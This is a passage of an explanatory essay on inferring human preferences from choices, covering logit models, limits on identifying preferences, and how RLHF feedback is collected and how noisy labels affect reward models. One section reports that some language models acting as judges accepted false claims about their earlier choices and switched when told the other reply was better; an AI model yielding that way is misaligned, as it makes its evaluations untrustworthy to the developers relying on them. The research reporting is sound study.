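Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with invented market shares for soft drinks. Shoppers split evenly between Pepsi and 7-Up, and also between Coke and 7-Up, so the logit rule implies that they like Pepsi and Coke equally. But when Pepsi and Coke are both on the shelf, 98% take Pepsi. The reason is that Pepsi's presence makes Coke less attractive relative to 7-Up, an effect the fitted model captured.

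They also tested the model on real choices. In a set of 81,086 journeys by Londoners, it assigned a typical probability of 53% to the way people actually travelled, compared with 42% for a plain logit model. A flexible model that ignored the other options reached 51%, so most of the gain was not due to context. On a dataset of shopping trips around San Francisco, allowing more than three options to interact at once made almost no difference, which makes the results easier to interpret.

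Better predictions do not settle what people want. Suppose the model shows that residents are more likely to choose Sunday opening when a shorter version of it is also offered. The staff still have to decide whether residents' real preference is the one they show with that decoy or without it. Choices also reveal context effects only in relative terms. If a decoy raises the utility of every option by the same amount, nobody's choice changes, so no model of those choices can detect the effect.

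### Preferences or mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want. They treat a person as a set of wants and a planner that turns those wants into actions. Observers see only the actions, and many combinations of wants and planner produce the same ones.

Suppose a resident always ticks the recording booth on a list of options. They may want the booth and be good at choosing what they want. They may hate it and reliably choose what they like least. Or they may have no preference and tick it out of habit. All three explanations fit every choice the resident will make, so observing more choices won't show which is correct.

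The logit rule has a small version of this problem. Reversing the sign of every utility and of b leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the data can't show which signs are right. Analysts require b to be positive, which amounts to the sensible assumption that people tend to choose what they prefer.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a preference for simple theories doesn't rule out the theory with the perfectly perverse resident, however absurd it seems. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. Turning a sensible theory into its opposite takes two extra minus signs, which add almost nothing to the program's length. Worse, the theory a thoughtful person would give is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe every human bias and how strong it is, such as how far a social security number moves the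 price someone will pay for wine. The theory that people want exactly what they do doesn't have to describe any biases.

*Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022) proves that, under fairly general conditions, an analyst who knows only how much effort it takes someone to pay attention can rule out almost no pattern of choice, because nearly any behaviour is the best response to some set of preferences. The analyst therefore still needs assumptions about preferences, even though people can be expected to look harder when more is at stake.

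Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree, so the two conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and value-learning systems need some too.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, investigated how few assumptions are needed to infer what people want from what they choose. One option is to assume that people come close to getting what they want. Another is to watch them on tasks where the goal is known, learn what mistakes they make, and allow for those mistakes elsewhere. The library could try the second option by asking a question with an obvious answer, such as whether residents would rather have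 Sunday opening for six hours or for two at the same cost. The answers would at least confirm that b is positive.

Shah and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated people with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. Learning the biases helped, but the neural network they used to imitate human planning was inaccurate, and its errors outweighed the benefit. They concluded that designers would need to combine data with what psychologists already know about bias. They were using the planning networks of 2019, and better ones could change that conclusion. Their approach also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes on similar tasks, so what the library learns from a question about opening hours may not apply to one about recording booths.

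Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assumed that they knew people's goal and inferred what people had overlooked. Their simulated driver wants to reach a destination without hitting anything but tends not to notice ice. The method estimates how strongly the driver ignores ice from the routes it takes. A standard analysis, which assumed that the driver saw everything, could explain those routes only by treating the driver as liking ice. It wrongly predicted that the driver would mostly avoid one of two icy patches, when the driver crossed both about equally often.

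That failure depends partly on how simple the analysis required the driver's preferences to be. If every square of the road had its own value, some set of values could probably reproduce the routes, but it would be of little use for predicting how the driver would behave on a different road. Banerjee and colleagues also recovered the biases of simulated drivers in traffic scenes recorded from real roads, using 12 minutes of driving for each. They have not yet tried the method on human drivers.

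An analyst doesn't always need to identify a single set of preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that preferences inferred from someone's choices in sufficiently different environments can carry over to a new one, even when several sets of preferences fit those choices. This helps when all the sets that fit lead to the same action. The proof doesn't resolve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because it assumes the analyst knows how the person turns preferences into choices.

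### When mistakes are informative

Mistakes can even make people's preferences easier to infer, if the analyst understands the mistakes. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges in much the same way whether or not they care about speed, so watching them gave the analyst almost none of the information needed to identify their preferences. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by leaving the road, while one who cares less merges normally, so watching the short-sighted driver gave the analyst about half of that information.

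Ordinary inconsistency is also informative. If Ben always chose the recording booth over Sunday opening, the staff would know which he preferred but not by how much. If he chooses it 62% of the time and b is 2, they can calculate that he prefers it by only a quarter of a unit. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases choices that follow the logit rule reveal everything about a person's preferences when perfectly rational choices would reveal nothing.

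The benefit disappears if the analyst assumes the wrong kind of mistake. When Chan and colleagues interpreted systematically biased behaviour as ordinary logit noise, the results were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted walker heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to see. An analyst who assumes logit noise would conclude that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one, and would make the same mistake about a resident who ticks the first decent service on the page.

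In many of the simulations, knowing roughly what mistake someone was making (that they were short-sighted, but not how short-sighted) gave much better results than assuming logit noise. No real people took part, because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences to check the answer.

The library could build a rough model of this kind from its randomly ordered forms. Suppose the ticks suggest that about half of residents look only at the first two services and the rest read all 24. A tick for a service further down the list can only come from someone who read everything, so it shifts the odds that the service is the favourite by the full 5.8 to 1. A tick for one of the top two services could come from either group, so it shifts the odds by only 2.1 to 1.

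## Collecting human feedback to train AI models

AI developers also infer preferences from choices, but they use far more of them, usually from people they know little about. In RLHF, developers use these choices to train a reward model, whose scores then guide the AI model's training.

Suppose the library wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions. Someone asks how to renew a book, the chatbot drafts two replies, and a rater picks the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score, r, and training adjusts the scores to reduce

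loss = −ln [1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))]

The loss is 0.69 when the two replies have equal scores and 0.13 when the chosen one scores two units higher. The part in square brackets is the logit choice rule for two options, with b fixed at 1.

### Why most developers use pairs

Training a model by asking people to compare outputs two at a time takes many comparisons. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at over 700 for a task as simple as teaching a robot to walk forward.

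To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI in 2022 had raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, rank between four and nine replies at a time. Ranking nine replies produces 36 pairwise comparisons from nine readings, while judging each pair separately would take 72. But the 36 comparisons are not independent, because a rater who misreads one reply can get all eight comparisons that include it wrong.

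Developers can also train a reward model on whole rankings, as with the Starling models (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), but pairs are still the usual method. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) finds that a reward model needs fewer answers from raters when each answer covers more options, but it assumes that raters can see only a few options at a time because people cannot judge a large number well.

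Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues made a similar argument in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (November 2025). They wrote that asking someone to pick the best of N replies "becomes impractical as N grows", while choosing between two requires only one small decision. This is plausible, but they did not test it by giving anyone a long list.

Few studies have directly tested overload among raters. An obvious test would be to randomly give raters two, four or nine replies and measure how consistently they answered. Kompatscher and colleagues came closest, with an interface that groups similar video clips of a robot's movements. The user picks two groups and marks the better one. In a trial with experts, this produced 86.7% more preferences than showing two clips at a time.

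That result favours showing more options, but a count of preferences doesn't measure how carefully people formed them. The researchers also found that robots learned better from group comparisons, but they used simulated raters, which can't feel overloaded. People can also take in a video of a robot much faster than nine paragraphs of text.

Single ratings, such as a thumbs-up, take even less effort than comparing pairs. But *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that they are poor at separating items of similar quality, which developers need to do when most replies are decent. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) also cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give such ratings.

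### Users as raters

Developers collect feedback from both professional raters and users. ChatGPT occasionally shows someone two replies to their question and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of replies to their own questions, but have no particular reason to judge carefully. The company can't easily check their choices, since it doesn't choose the questions and can't keep asking users to repeat their judgments.

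Cai and Li propose taking the two replies from different models, one stronger than the other. If careful users prefer the stronger model's reply with probability p, a given user picks it with probability

1/2 + h(p − 1/2)

where h is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always chooses carefully. If p is 70%, a user with h = 0.5 picks the stronger model 60% of the time. The developer can then drop users whose h seems low.

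At these rates, it takes around 40 comparisons to tell a careful user from a random clicker, which is a lot when users see them only occasionally. The method also assumes that everyone would prefer the stronger model equally often if they paid attention. A resident who likes the weaker model's chatty style would look careless, and the filter would remove a real preference.

### What pairs leave unsolved

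Choosing between two replies is unlikely to overload a rater, but they may still not know which they prefer, and their click counts as much as anyone else's.

People may often be unsure which reply they prefer when both are good. Chang and colleagues had online workers choose topics, question pairs of well-known chatbots about them, and say which reply they preferred. Reward models given only the text predicted the choice correctly about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers think the accuracy was this low because the replies seldom had errors that a non-expert would notice.

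Workers also paid more attention to the start of a reply than to the rest, which some barely read. A rater may therefore compare only the opening sentences of two replies, while the reward model is trained as if the choice reflected the full text of both. This resembles choice set misspecification, except that the rater has overlooked parts of the options rather than whole options.

### Raters who did not notice a swap

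Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold their choices by adapting the choice blindness experiment, in which people defended photographs they had not picked. Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of chatbot replies to choose between, taken from a public Anthropic dataset for RLHF research. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants one reply on a new page, told them they had selected it, and asked why. Four times per person, the reply shown was the one they had rejected.

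Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the rest. Of the 50 people, 39 never objected. Wu sorted the explanations by which reply they fitted.

| Explanation | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the reply they had chosen | 18 |
| Fitted the reply they had chosen | 69 |
| Fitted the reply they had rejected | 42 |
| Too vague to fit either | 71 |

One participant chose a sensible answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the rejected answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

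The 69 explanations that fitted the original choice, however, suggest that these people remembered what they liked and paid little attention to the new page. An unnoticed swap therefore doesn't prove the first choice was arbitrary. Nine people who never objected also described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, so they may have noticed it and kept quiet.

The 91% does not measure the share of RLHF labels that are wrong, because developers do not swap raters' choices and an ordinary system would have stored the original click before the explanation page appeared. Wu leaves retesting the choices to later work. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. This is better evidence that many preferences were weak, although people with firm but different tastes would also disagree.

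The sample was small, and all 18 objections came from 11 people. AI models sorted most of the explanations. The page showed only one reply, whereas professional rating tools often keep both on screen, which would probably make a swap easier to spot.

Replacing people with AI judges did not clearly solve the problem. Wu told 15 language models, all older than today's best, that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some models relied on their earlier written reasoning to catch the mistake. When Wu had the models first answer with only a letter, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the errors, up from 1.5%. When Wu described the choice correctly but said the other reply was much better, the typical model switched 91% of the time.

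### How wrong labels affect a reward model

Wu then took the dataset's 160,800 training pairs, reversed some of the labels at random, and trained reward models on the result. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse replies halved when 16% of labels were wrong for a small model, and when 33% were wrong for a larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model gave the preferred reply the higher score, changed much less. These are the small model's results:

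| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs on which the model changed its pick |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Simple arithmetic predicts roughly this halving. Suppose raters prefer one reply 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of two units under the logit rule with b = 1. Reversing 20% of the labels at random lowers the share to 73% and the gap to one unit. For a very close pair, the gap halves when 25% of the labels are wrong. The better reply still scores higher in both cases, which is why accuracy holds up. Like a lower b, random errors shrink the gaps without changing the order, provided there are enough answers.

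More worryingly, the last column of the table shows that the model changed its pick on 11% of test pairs when 10% of labels were reversed. Its accuracy fell by less than one point because many of the changes cancelled out. Some picks would probably change even if Wu retrained the model on the same labels. Still, a developer who watched only the accuracy could miss a real change in what the model rewards.

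To test whether this matters in use, Wu had a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model choose the best reply to each prompt, and scored the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the chosen replies improved on a random pick. With 50% reversed, they did not improve at all, because the labels were then random. But even this reward model gave its chosen replies higher scores as it had more to choose from, so a developer looking only at its scores would not have noticed the problem.

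Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Wu argues this is serious because raters are most likely to be unsure about close pairs. However, raters who guess will get about half of those pairs right, and Wu reversed all of them. The test is closer to a case where something makes raters choose wrongly every time, such as a habit of picking the longer reply.

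Large errors in feedback data can go unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-generated ratings. Correcting the bug changed the preferred reply in nearly half the examples, yet people found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Statistical tests could detect the errors in Wu's own study, but they required either several trained models or a clean version for comparison, which developers usually don't have.

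### Training raters and changing the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit the rule that a reward model assumes people follow. Participants watched pairs of short clips from a game in which a van loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin, and earns 50 for reaching its destination.

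Suppose people are comparing two clips of a van. In the first, the van picks up a coin while driving away from its destination. In the second, it drives straight towards the destination but hasn't arrived when the clip ends. The first van earns more points, even though the second is driven better. Most RLHF systems for tasks like this assume that people judge by the points earned in the clip, but people left to themselves lean towards judging the decisions. A system that is wrong about how people judge will infer their preferences incorrectly.

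The researchers tried to move people towards each rule in turn and compared them with people who had no such help.

| Change | People in each group | Did more people judge by points? | Did more people judge by decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant figure beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to use the rule | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, then asking about another | 10 | Yes | No clear change |
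| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear change |

Showing people the figures only proves that they can be influenced. It isn't a practical way to collect feedback, because a developer who could calculate the figures would already know what people wanted. Training people is more practical, but learning to judge decisions in one game and then learning a second game seems to have tired them.

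Rewording the question is the easiest change. Researchers compared the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" with questions about which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making. The effects were small. In a version of the game with random tunnels, one question moved people towards a rule that the researchers had not intended.

Most of the changes led to reward models that played the game better, but training people to judge by points led to worse ones. The groups were tiny, and the distinction between points and decisions matters less for single chatbot replies than for long tasks. The library can still borrow the idea by asking raters "Which reply would help this resident renew the book?" instead of "Which reply is better?" The answers would be easier to interpret, though the library would learn nothing about which tone people liked.

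### Using response time

The time someone takes to choose between replies may show how strongly they prefer one, which the click alone doesn't. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, which assumes that a person gathers evidence for each option until the balance reaches a threshold, then chooses. A stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster, so the person decides sooner. If we ignore the times, the model gives the ordinary logit rule.

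Suppose 70 residents prefer a short reply by one unit, and 30 prefer a long one by three. With b = 2, the short reply wins by about 62 votes to 38. But the average resident prefers the long reply by 0.2 units, because the minority feels more strongly. The library can't learn this from anonymous votes, however many it collects. In the drift-diffusion model, the 30 who prefer the long reply take about 44% as long to decide as the others, and Echenique and colleagues prove that the average preference can be recovered from choices and decision times together.

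The method worked on simulated data. It was also tested on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. On a scale where 1 means the estimated preferences match the target perfectly in direction, the method scored about 0.998. Using choices alone already scored about 0.994, which left little room for improvement, so this isn't a demanding test.

Nobody has yet shown that inferring the strength of preferences from response times works on chatbot replies, and the standard datasets don't record those times. Long replies also take longer to read, whatever the rater thinks of them. The method assumes that everyone waits for the same amount of evidence before choosing, so if a rater clicks at once out of indifference, the model will treat that choice as a strong preference. Developers would need to filter out careless raters first. Raters might also hurry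 if they learned that quick answers counted for more.

Chang and colleagues recorded other signals, including mouse movements and, through a webcam, where people were looking. Adding these to a reward model raised its accuracy from 55% to 64%. The mouse data helped more than the gaze data, especially for long replies that people had to scroll through. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose which signals to keep using all their data, including the parts they later tested on. Some residents would also object to having their eye movements tracked at a library.

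### Asking a few well-chosen questions

Another way to get more from raters is to choose the pairs carefully. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) finds that with a limited budget, a method of selecting informative pairs works better than picking them at random. Developers can also choose the raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as the textbook, describes models that give each rater their own b, so that a developer can send a question to whoever is likely to answer most reliably. Many of these models assume that a rater is equally reliable on every subject.

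Under the logit rule, an answer reveals most about the gap between two replies when the rater is equally likely to choose either. A method that selects informative pairs will therefore tend to select the ones raters are least sure about. That works if their errors are random and cancel out, but not if the position or length of the replies determines which one they choose in close cases.

Pădurean and colleagues used well-chosen pairs to find the best reply for one user rather than to train a general reward model. Their system starts with a pool of 20 text replies or 40 images. It repeatedly asks the user to compare the current favourite with the rival that could beat it by the widest margin, given the answers so far. After each answer, it rules out any guess about the user's tastes that contradicts that answer.

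They tested it with 960 people online. The table shows how often people who answered according to their own tastes preferred the final choice to the AI model's default answer.

| Task | Comparisons | Reply picked at random | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner and other food suggestions | 5 | 44% | 73% | 79% |
| Dinner and other food suggestions | 10 | 44% | 77% | 86% |
| Images | 10 | 42% | 78% | 80% |
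| Images | 20 | 42% | 79% | 82% |

Asking any questions at all helped much more than choosing the pairs well. The nine-point advantage after ten food comparisons is nearly twice its standard error, and the other advantages in the table could easily be due to chance. The advantages were larger among people playing a character whose tastes the researchers had described, which suggests that the method works best when people know what they want.

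The system treats every answer as correct, so one careless click can rule out the user's real tastes for the rest of the session. The researchers consider this assumption reasonable for short tasks in which people have clear preferences, and Ana would probably do well with the system. They did not compare it with letting people pick from the whole pool, even though 20 one-sentence dinner suggestions are quick to read.

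### Whether asking changes what people want

Training raters and rewording questions may change raters' preferences as well as their answers. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that asking about a preference helps to form it. They cite research in which people came to like an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak. If they are right, the raters who most need help answering are also those whose preferences are easiest to change.

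Wu mentions two further studies that used the swapping trick. In one, people later chose faces in line with the swapped choices they had accepted. In the other, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, which shifted how they intended to vote.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they changed only how people turned their wants into answers. This was largely true by design in their experiments, because they had told participants what everything in the game was worth. Nobody tells people what friendliness or brevity is worth, so the experiments can't show whether training people how to answer would also change how much they want those qualities.

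The worry seems small for someone paid to compare two replies to a stranger's question, but it is more serious for people who use a chatbot every day and whose clicks help shape how it responds to them. Raters may also change their answers on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who knew they were teaching an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

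### Whether preferences are the right target

Developers who rely on pairwise feedback can argue that it is noisy but good enough when one reply is clearly better. Wu's results partly support them, since reward models still worked despite a fair number of random errors. The argument is weakest for close pairs and questions of value, where there may be no clearly better reply and many raters may err in the same direction.

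Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to validate the answers first, but what counts as a valid answer depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who supply evidence, and raters who have authority to decide. The library's staff can drop a rater who keeps departing from the librarians' standards if the raters' only job is to apply those standards. But if the raters represent the town, dropping one takes away that person's vote, and the staff would need a better reason than inconsistency.

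Kanwal and Tran reject treating preferences as a fixed target. Someone may want to watch another video tonight, pass an exam next month and be a well-informed person, and these wants can conflict. They also change over time, partly because of the AI system. A system that aims only to satisfy preferences could succeed by making people want whatever is easiest to provide.

They would have the system aim for a person's well-being over time, within limits on how it may change that person. One limit concerns conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values:

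sum over t of g^t · D_t ≤ L

D_t is the amount of conflict at time t, g is a number up to 1 that can give later conflict less weight, and L is the most total conflict the designers will allow. A reading app that kept offering thrillers to someone trying to study history would add to the total every evening. Another limit concerns whether the person, looking back at the end, would approve of how things went. A system could pass that test by talking the person into approving, so they also want limits on manipulation.

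Their criticism of fixed preferences is stronger than their alternative, which they present as a sketch. Nobody can observe well-being directly, so a system would have to estimate it from behaviour, feedback and language, which have all the problems described above. Somebody also has to choose L. And an AI system that must never risk making things worse according to anyone's past or future preferences may end up doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this difficulty in earlier work on changing preferences.

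Under the October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, models should serve what people value, within boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. They should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. An instruction avoids some of the problems of a comparison because the person isn't limited to the options on the screen. A resident who types "just tell me which button to press" tells the library's chatbot that they want a short, direct answer, which they couldn't do by choosing between two long replies.
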